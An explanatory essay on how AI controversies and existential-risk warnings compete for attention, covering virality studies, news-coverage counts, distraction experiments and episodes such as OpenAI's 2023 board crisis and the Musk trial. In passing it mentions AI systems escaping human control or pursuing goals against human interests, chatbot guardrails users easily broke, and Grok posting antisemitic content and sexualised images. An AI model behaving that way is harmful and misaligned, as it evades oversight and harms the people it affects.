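### Posts about the other side

Naming a political opponent seems to help a post spread much more than using moral-emotional words does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden studied 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to each political side, including politicians' names and labels such as "left-wing" and "conservative". Each word about the other side increased the odds of a share by about 67 percent on average. The increase was 29 to 57 percent for news outlets and 58 to 180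 percent for members of Congress. Moral-emotional words in the same posts predicted 5 to 17 percent more shares.

If the 67 percent is treated as a multiplier, the post that would have got 100 shares gets 167 with one such word. Without that word, it would need slightly more than four moral-emotional words to reach 167. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data and different models.

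The word "animosity" in the study's title is partly an inference, since the researchers counted mentions of the other side, not insults. One of the most popular posts by a liberal outlet said only that President Trump had been impeached, and 82,886 people shared it. Liberal outlets could hardly report the main news of those years without naming Trump. Among conservative outlets on Facebook, words about their own side increased sharing about as much as words about the other side, by 37 and 35 percent respectively. Fame and news value therefore explain some of the effect.

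Fame can't easily explain the results for Congress. Republican members' tweets got 15 percent fewer retweets for each word about their own side, which included the most famous politician in the country, and 180 percent more for each word about the other side. Reactions on Facebook also suggest hostility. Each word about conservatives multiplied "angry" reactions to liberal outlets' posts by 3.3, and each word about liberals multiplied angry reactions to conservative outlets' posts by 1.8.

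The two sides in the study were political parties, and it did not test the names of AI companies or their founders. Such a name might have the same effect on readers who already see the company or founder as an opponent, but it would mean little to readers who have no opinion of them.

### What the ranking software shows to others

In April 2023, Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of *engagement*, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. Angry replies also count as engagement, so this kind of ranking can promote a post that most of its readers dislike.

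In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how Twitter's ranking algorithm changed people's feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets, in random order, for the emotions the tweets expressed, their politics and whether the user wanted to see more like them. The second set reflects the users' own choices of whom to follow, so the difference between the sets is a fair estimate of what the ranking added.

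The largest difference between the algorithmically ranked tweets and those in the chronological feed was in anger. The ranked tweets expressed more of it by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall (0.06). The algorithm was good at finding political tweets that people would react to, but users valued these less than the political tweets in the chronological feed (−0.18).

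The software is only partly to blame, because many people apparently want to read that their opponents have behaved badly, but not that their own side has. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

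The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study examined the software at one point in time; it has probably changed since. More recent research suggests that what users engage with still conflicts with what they prefer. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American X users. They attribute the mismatch between feeds and users' stated values to tensions in what users themselves engage with.

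### How quickly attention moves on

A post that gets through all these stages usually stays popular only briefly. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) measured daily use of the world's 50 most popular hashtags in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. Over the study period, the peaks in hashtag use became steeper and more frequent. Because the number of hashtags was fixed at 50, the result isn't just a consequence of people tweeting about more subjects. However, a hashtag is only a rough label for a subject, and a long argument about AI may continue under several hashtags in turn.

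Studies of the words people used on Twitter found that attention to COVID-19 peaked in late January 2020 and then collapsed, according to *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo*. Most of the deaths came later, so attention was only weakly linked to danger, and the same could be true for AI.

Most people forget an individual controversy within days, but a dispute between people tends to produce new events that can renew attention. One person posts an accusation, the other replies, an employee resigns, and a lawyer files a complaint. A warning about a danger that has not yet happened doesn't produce news in this way, unless there is an accident or an alarming experiment.

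### A controversy and a warning side by side

None of these studies measured posts about existential risk from AI, so applying their findings to such posts takes some guesswork. In one hypothetical post, a former employee accuses the head of an AI company of lying to his board, and the company's rivals join in. In another, a group of scientists warns that a future AI system could escape human control and kill everyone.

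| Feature | The controversy | The warning | Evidence that it helps a post spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named culprit | The head of the company | Nobody in particular | Indirect, from posts about political opponents |
| Two sides | His critics and his defenders | Everyone is a possible victim | Strong for political parties |
| A fresh event | A new accusation | An argument that readers may have seen before | Indirect, from how fast hashtags rise and fall |
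| Ease of comment | Anyone can have a view on lying | Readers may feel they need technical knowledge | Very little |

Rathje and colleagues come closest to testing whether naming a culprit helps a post spread, but they counted politicians' names together with party labels, so their figures don't show whether naming a person works better than naming a group. Extinction warnings often name neither a person nor a group. They describe a structural problem in which several companies race one another because none trusts the others to stop, so an angry reader has no obvious person to blame.

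Of the four features, ease of commenting is the most plausible explanation but has the least evidence. Ranking software that counts replies should favour posts that are easy to reply to, but none of these studies measured how easy posts were to answer. The closest result comes from the Upworthy trials, where headlines in more complex language got slightly fewer clicks in one version of the analysis, while another version showed no clear difference.

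If scientists warning about existential risk from AI name the company they consider most reckless, they give readers someone to blame and two sides to choose between. Those are some of the features that help a controversy spread, but readers may then argue about the company instead of the danger.

### Shouldn't warnings of doom spread too?

Warnings about extinction are about as negative as a message can be, and many are also moral, because they accuse somebody of risking other people's lives. If negative and moral posts spread well, these warnings should too.

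The tweets about climate change support this objection. Of the three subjects in the 2017 study, climate change is the most like AI risk, since it is a worldwide danger whose worst effects lie in the future. Each negative moral-emotional word in these tweets predicted 31 percent more retweets, while positive ones made no significant difference. Burton and his colleagues list "kill" as a moral-emotional word, so a post saying that AI could kill us all would contain at least one.

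But climate change was already a partisan dispute in the United States, and the words may have spread because readers were angry at their opponents rather than afraid of climate change. Fear itself counts as emotional but not moral, and purely emotional words had weaker and less consistent effects. Sadness seems to reduce sharing. In an exploratory analysis, Brady and colleagues found that sad language predicted about 27 percent fewer retweets on average across the three subjects. A sad post about human extinction might therefore be shared less than an angry one about a chief executive's salary.

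Negative language doesn't always help a post spread. In tweets about same-sex marriage, negative moral-emotional words predicted 13 percent fewer retweets and positive ones predicted 92 percent more. Most tweets on the subject were positive at the time. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that in tweets mentioning research articles about the disease, each positive word predicted 7.5 percent more retweets and negative words had no clear effect. Tweets about alarming research resemble expert warnings about AI more closely than tweets about gun control do.

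A common threat might also lead people to share posts out of solidarity. In July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and eight days later Joe Biden ended his campaign for re-election. Hostility to the other side had been the best predictor of engagement with partisan posts, but after these events solidarity with one's own side became a much better predictor, according to *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*. But each event was a sudden threat to one party's leadership. Possible extinction threatens both parties and has no date, so it's unclear whether people would react to it in the same way.

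A frightening post about AI will probably spread further than a dull one. But it competes with controversies, which are usually also negative and moral, and which have an opponent to attack. On current estimates, having an opponent increases a post's spread more than moral language does.

A warning that spreads by making people angry may still not get them to act. A study of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions found that moral outrage helped the posts spread but didn't always lead people to sign (Dolan, 2025, *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*). Signing a petition online takes about a minute, and most of what campaigners want from the public on AI takes longer.

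## How much AI news concerns existential risk, and does it displace present harms?

Warnings about extinction from AI may not spread easily on social media, but some press critics think newspapers and news sites give them far too much space. Others complain that journalists neglect the subject. Neither side usually says what share of AI news it should get, and researchers have only recently begun to measure the actual share.

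Many of the critics also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The amount of coverage alone doesn't show whether this is true. Readers can worry about both at the same time, even if extinction gets a lot of coverage. But even if it gets little, a few articles in the right week might change what a minister puts on a summit's agenda.

### Two complaints about the press

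The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote a book about the backlash against social media companies before she turned to AI coverage. In April 2023, she wrote that mass media played "a key role" in promoting "AI doomers" (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), and she argued on a podcast that they distract the public from real problems. She found the panic about AI much more extreme than the one about social media, and asked prominent AI journalists why. One told her that AI could do much more than Facebook ever could, and another pointed out that people don't see every transformative technology as a threat to humanity's existence, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

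In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a *Washington Post* article called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes both and disagrees with the *Nature* editorial. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with "Another week, another story" about AI as a threat to the human race.

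The opposite complaint, that people don't take the risk seriously enough, is older. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that people were tempted to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that this could be "our worst mistake in history". After hundreds of executives and academics signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, the *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, because experts were debating the threat even though they didn't agree it was real.

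Both complaints may overlook most of what the press publishes about AI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen accepts that some journalists favour frightening stories, but argues that industry leads most coverage and that the tone is generally positive. Researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which Nielsen directed, found in 2018 that nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies also found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nearly all of this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the pattern has lasted, extinction and bias both compete for news space mainly with product launches.

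### Coverage before ChatGPT

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found just over 2,000 in the English-language press since 2005, including about 200 in British newspapers, the first of which appeared in 2007. Like any keyword count, this is only a rough guide to how much coverage there was.

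Her history of the British coverage is more informative. Journalists mostly wrote about existential risk from AI in response to events or remarks by famous people. They covered the 2012 opening of a Cambridge research centre, which some tabloids nicknamed the centre for Terminator studies, and Elon Musk's remark that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In 2014 a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine prompted the article by Hawking and his colleagues.

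Existential risk seems to have been a rare subject in the American press just before ChatGPT. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles with AI as a central topic from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students recorded the drawbacks and benefits that each article mentioned. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Bias and inequality came up in 25 percent, and surveillance or loss of privacy in 20 percent.

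Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The published breakdown lists every type of harm that appeared in at least 5 percent of the articles, and this one is not listed, so at most ten articles mentioned it. A broader category for unforeseen risks and AI as a "run-away train" appeared in 9 percent, and may include some stories about loss of control. Mass unemployment was similarly rare, appearing in five articles. The three newspapers gave little space to either fear, and most of the harms they discussed were already happening.

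An article's choice of sources seems to have affected its tone. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent were mainly positive. Coverage was most critical when activists appeared, but they appeared in only eight articles.

These newspapers are not typical of the press, and the data are now old. All three published far more about AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, than in the year Vicsek and her colleagues studied.

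### Why 20 percent is only a ceiling

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of 2023. The researchers searched for articles containing any of 40 keywords, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They found 178,172 web addresses on recognised news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and downloaded 31,252 of the articles. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier classifications.

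In the American sample, 20.0 percent of the articles reported a harm in the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This is the category for an AI system that escapes human control, so it is tempting to conclude that a fifth of AI news is about existential risk. But the category has five subcategories:

- AI that pursues its own goals against human interests
- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development
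- AI that is unreliable
- AI whose decisions nobody can explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems

Only the first two have much to do with extinction. An article about a delivery robot accident or about whether chatbots can suffer would also count towards the 20 percent.

The percentage is also based only on articles that reported harms, not on all AI news. Across the six countries, 2,366 articles fell into the category, which is 19.1 percent of the articles that reported harms but 7.6 percent of all the articles the researchers downloaded. If a quarter of the 2,366 concerned loss of control over AI, which is a guess, they would make up 1.9 percent of all downloaded articles.

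The 20 percent figure is an upper limit for stories in which the AI system itself is the danger, but not for all stories about existential risk. GPT-4o put each harm into a single category, and some routes to extinction belong in other categories. For example, a warning that terrorists could use AI to design a virus counts as "malicious actors and misuse", and a warning that competition between companies leads them to release unsafe systems counts as "socioeconomic and environmental harms".

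### What left and right outlets wrote about

Allaham and his colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to compare American outlets by political leaning. Each figure below is the percentage of a group's articles on AI harms that reported a harm of the given type. An article can count in several rows.

| Type of harm | All US outlets | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
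| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones because they often wrote about discrimination against conservatives. They complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia could skew its answers to the left, and that the government might "make AI woke". Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system flagged her as a carjacking suspect.

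The category therefore includes both a present harm and a controversy about a product's politics. Many of the right-wing outlets' stories in this category were about whether a chatbot leans left, so their higher total doesn't show that they pay more attention to the victims of biased algorithms.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed on safety. Left-wing outlets tended to write about AI that wasn't good enough, such as a ChatGPT whose "crude guardrails" users could easily break. Right-wing outlets focused on AI with dangerous capabilities, including the power to "annihilate" humankind. These descriptions are based on selected examples, so they don't show how often either side wrote about extinction.

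The right-wing sample is also small and unusual. It makes up only 5.8 percent of the American articles, and about three-quarters of it comes from Hot Air, the Daily Caller and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media, so it was likely to report liberal bias in chatbots too.

A more general problem is that the researchers couldn't download more than four-fifths of the articles they had found, because of paywalls, sign-up requirements and dead links. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied about a quarter of the American articles on harms. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Free sites may run more alarming stories because they depend on clicks, but business sites may run more stories about markets and jobs.

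GPT-4o's judgement is less of a concern, because it did well overall when checked against 300 harms that the researchers had classified themselves, and it made no mistakes in the safety category.

### A narrower count in 27 countries

The same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, measured existential risk directly in a related study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). It used similar keywords and the same period but covered 27 countries. Of the 42,853 articles downloaded, 16,312 reported harms. The researchers read 1,060 of the harms themselves and created a separate category for existential risk, which covers human extinction, loss of control over AI, and conflict between AI's goals and human interests.

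Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7.24 percent of those that reported harms and about 2.8 percent of all the articles the team downloaded. Of the articles on harms, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9 percent mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Environmental damage from AI appeared in only 1.86 percent, so existential risk was in almost four times as many articles. If coverage of existential risk displaced coverage of a present harm, that harm seems more likely to have been environmental damage than job losses or bias, but the percentages don't show whether this happened.

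Coverage of existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and least common in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it in 9.1 percent of their articles on harms and left-wing outlets in 6.8 percent. That difference is too small to suggest that only one side of the press covers existential risk.

The 7.24 percent figure is less exact than it looks because GPT-4o was less accurate at this classification. The researchers kept only categories in which it caught at least 70 percent of the harms that belonged there, but in some of these, little more than 60 percent of the harms it included were correct. If it caught every harm involving existential risk but 35 percent of those it labelled were mistakes, the true share would be about 4.7 percent (7.24 × 0.65). If it missed 30 percent of them and made no false labels, the share would be about 10.3 percent (7.24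 ÷ 0.7). These calculations treat articles and individual harms as equivalent, but they suggest that 5 to 10 percent is a safer estimate.

Both studies found that existential risk was a minor part of AI news between 2022 and 2024, but they can't confirm each other because they share authors, cover the same period and use the same source of articles. Their findings count against the claim that existential risk dominated coverage over the whole period. They don't show that the topic was neglected, since someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may find 3 percent of AI coverage excessive.

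### Busy months and quiet years

Existential risk can account for a small share of AI coverage over a year and still get heavy coverage for a few weeks. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, 30 of them about existential risk. If 20 of those 30 appear in a single month, when the paper publishes 100 articles about AI, then existential risk is the subject of one in five AI articles that month and one in 90 during the rest of the year.

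Something like this probably happened in 2023. In March, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems. In May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI, and the extinction statement followed at the end of that month. Weiss-Blatt and the editors of *Nature* made their complaints during these months. They may have accurately described what they saw, even though the average for 2022 to 2024 was low.

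The averages may also be out of date, because a count that ends in October 2024 can't reflect later surges in attention. No figure seems to have been published for existential risk's share of AI news in 2025 or 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets between January and June 2026. The topics it studied more closely included military uses of AI, a backlash among Generation Z and the role of chief executives in shaping opinion. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

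Anyone who repeats the count must decide which warnings qualify as existential. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. A collapse from which humanity recovered after two centuries would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe in the strict sense. Newspaper articles rarely give coders enough detail to tell the difference.

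Weiss-Blatt now also objects to how the press treats the people who give such warnings. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticizes a documentary for presenting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, as if their views deserved equal weight. Counting articles can't settle this dispute, because the right balance depends on how strong the arguments for existential risk are.

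### Does news about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Even before ChatGPT, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence could distract the public from more pressing issues. One scholar said such stories are vivid and easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence poses the greatest risk.

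Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about existential risk change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. The researchers balanced each sample for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

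The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second saw five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The items came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not tone.

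Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI would cause the outcome or be capable of causing it (*capability*), whether the outcome would occur within ten years (*likelihood*), and how significant it would be if it did (*impact*). The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

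The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines in points on the scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
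| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently paid attention to them. Five of the six numbers in the last three rows are positive, but they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps a story about one danger of AI makes the technology seem more dangerous in general.

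The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in the second experiment, which a defender of the distraction claim would cite. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. When they asked the same question in the third experiment, they found a small rise. The *p*-value of that estimate (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But half of the participants in the second experiment were British, unlike in the third, so a small effect in some groups remains possible.

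Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is a little strange if they took the question literally, because the end of humanity would have a greater impact than almost anything else. They may have found it hard to rate the consequences of something they didn't expect to happen.

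The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less concerned about bias or job loss. The results are consistent with research on climate change during the pandemic, when attention to the climate fell but worry about it did not. In a University of Zurich press release about the study, titled *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and better supported by the experiments.

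### What the experiments leave out

The experiments compared participants who saw five headlines about extinction with a control group that saw no headlines, so stories about extinction and bias never competed for space. On a real homepage, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest. A closer test would show one group a page with five stories about present harms, and another group the same page with two of those stories replaced by stories about extinction. It would also let participants choose what to read, and ask them a week later what they remembered.

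Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate them all highly. The questions therefore measured concern rather than salience.

The experiments tested only whether fear of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Even if it doesn't, a steady supply of stories about chatbots and lost jobs could still make people less concerned about extinction. The participants' separate ratings don't rule this out, and people who warn about existential risk should worry more about this possibility.

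Most importantly, many critics were worried about people who allocate limited resources, not about ordinary readers. These people might be an editor with two reporters, a foundation with a fixed budget, or a committee with six days for hearings. If the committee spends four of those days on loss of control over AI, it has two left for everything else, even if every member cares about discrimination. An online survey with five headlines can't show how any of these people would decide.

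The United Kingdom's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). The Lords committee behind this view still didn't rule out catastrophe. The paper also argues that when rich countries focus on extinction, they overlook damage that AI is already doing in poorer ones, such as misinformation in Kenya.

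### What governments and donors did in 2023

The clearest evidence suggests that the extinction warnings of spring 2023 had not pushed present harms off the agenda by the end of the year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as safety. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". People also searched Google for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often after the surge of extinction coverage than before it.

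Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts that mainly address present harms.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and equality. The government justified this by saying that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of work is reasonable only if those bodies and governments do handle them.

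None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so a donor that paid in August may have decided before the extinction statement. Funding for work on present harms might also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Her organisation's larger grant doesn't refute that, though it makes the stronger versions of the claim hard to believe. The warnings may equally have helped by making AI a bigger subject, in which case campaigners against bias got a smaller share of a larger total.

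The distraction argument has persisted despite the experiments. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it among the standing criticisms of dramatic stories about AI. But Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, has said publicly that he was wrong about it. He thinks the evidence supports neither the version about individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, nor the version about the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, although the two groups are generally unwilling to work together.

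## What happened when controversies and safety warnings competed for the news?

Campaigners against AI bias and campaigners against extinction from AI may have helped each other get attention. A scandal at an AI company competes with warnings differently, because it usually involves famous people and is easy to follow. Several scandals since 2023 have broken within days of a serious warning about AI. In September 2026, the warnings themselves led the television news.

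A controversy *displaces* a safety concern if it reduces the number of people who hear about the concern, and *carries* it if it increases that number. Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company over safety, and 100,000 people would normally read about it. The next day, a scandal at the same company attracts 2 million readers, including 40,000 who read about it instead of the resignation. If 5 percent of the scandal's readers reach a paragraph about the resignation, and it is news to all of them, that adds 100,000 people and the total rises to 160,000. If only 1 percent do, the total falls to 80,000. The break-even point is 2 percent, so a big scandal can carry a concern even if most articles about the scandal never mention it. But many of the people who learn of the concern this way will have read one paragraph about it instead of a whole article.

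Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for any of the episodes in the table, so its last column is a judgement.

| Episode | Controversy | Safety matter at the time | Available data | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | The statement | Cumulative article counts | Wide coverage without a scandal |
| OpenAI board crisis, November 2023 | Sam Altman's dismissal and return | The board's duty to humanity | Record searches for "OpenAI" | Carried the concern, often unflatteringly |
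| Scarlett Johansson's complaint, May 2024 | A chatbot voice like hers | Safety leaders' resignations, a scientific paper and a summit | Searches for "OpenAI" below the 2023 peak | Unclear |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | None | The scenario | None | Tariff news may have displaced it |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | A chatbot praising Hitler | A new model without a safety report | Searches for "AI safety", already high | Carried a narrower concern |
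| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Fake images of real people | Weak safeguards | None on extinction | Drew attention to a present harm |
| Musk v. OpenAI, April–May 2026 | Two billionaires' feud | OpenAI's original mission | None | Left extinction in the background |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | His accusation against AI companies | Hacking by AI agents | Record views of a Wikipedia article | Made extinction the main story |

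### Two fights over who runs OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2023) compared these events to an episode of the satirical television series *Silicon Valley*.

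Reporters could hardly explain this drama without mentioning AI risk. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had a duty to humanity, not to investors. *CJR* described an open letter in which employees said the board had suggested to managers that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The reported tension between Altman and Helen Toner, one of the directors, reflected a wider disagreement about the least dangerous way to develop AI, though it also looked like personal politics. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* described the board as "stacked with serious believers in AI risk".

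Google searches for "OpenAI" peaked around the time of the crisis, according to Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024*. Searches can follow news coverage closely, and the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows that the two rose along nearly identical paths after ChatGPT's release. The peak is evidence of attention to OpenAI, but it is very weak evidence about attention to safety, because someone who searched for the company that week may only have wanted to know whether Altman was back.

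The crisis brought concern about existential risk to a huge audience, but it may also have made that concern less respectable among some of the people with the most influence over AI companies. Writing while events were still fresh, the journalist Max Read guessed in *The end of business class AI doomerism* that the crisis probably marked the beginning of the end of a period in which Silicon Valley investors and executives had "happily dabbled" in talk of existential risk.

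The link between the dismissal and AI risk was also weaker than it first seemed. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Many people may have learned about existential risk from a story in which it played only a small part.

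Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI nominally had more to do with safety. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its mission to develop AI for the good of humanity. He asked the court to remove both men and award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

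Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want a debate over AI's dangers. Japan Today's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* describes extinction and job losses as only a backdrop to the trial, although protesters regularly gathered outside the courthouse. Meanwhile, text messages between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became memes and inspired parody songs. The jury reached its verdict in less than two hours, and because the verdict depended on a deadline, reporters could explain it without mentioning AI's dangers.

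Counting articles about this trial by keyword would be misleading. The *Los Angeles Times* used the phrase "existential threat" in its report on the verdict, but it was referring to the threat that losing the case posed to OpenAI. A search for AI and "existential threat" would count that article as coverage of AI's danger to humanity.

The trial probably left some reporters with less time for other stories, since covering it could mean spending three weeks in a courtroom. It displaced safety coverage only if some of those stories would have been about safety, and nobody has compared AI reporters' work during the trial with their work in the weeks before and after.

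### Scarlett Johansson and the safety team

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. One of its voices was called Sky. The next day, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, announced that they were leaving. The company soon dissolved the team. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Three days later, Scarlett Johansson said that Sky sounded eerily like her and that she had turned down Sam Altman's request to voice the system.

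The film star complained six days after the resignations. In experiments by King and colleagues, the effect of a group of articles on Twitter discussion had fallen to about zero by the sixth day, so coverage of the resignations would probably have fallen that week even without her complaint.

Johansson's complaint is more likely to have displaced safety news that came out at the same time. On 20 May, the day of her statement, *Science* published a paper on extreme risks from AI by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. An international AI summit opened in Seoul the next day, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, made safety commitments there. Editors can easily shorten or leave out stories like these, as with the borderline disasters that lost coverage to the Olympics.

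The Seoul summit is the better test of the two because its organisers had set the date long before anyone knew about the complaint. A researcher could compare its coverage with that of the other AI summits. But it was smaller and less novel than the first one, at Bletchley Park in 2023, so it would probably have got less coverage even in a quiet news week.

Search data don't show whether attention shifted between the resignations and the voice. Statista's figures imply that "OpenAI" was a less popular search term in May 2024 than at its 2023 peak. However, people looking for news of either story would have typed the same company name, so the total could stay the same even if one story completely replaced the other.

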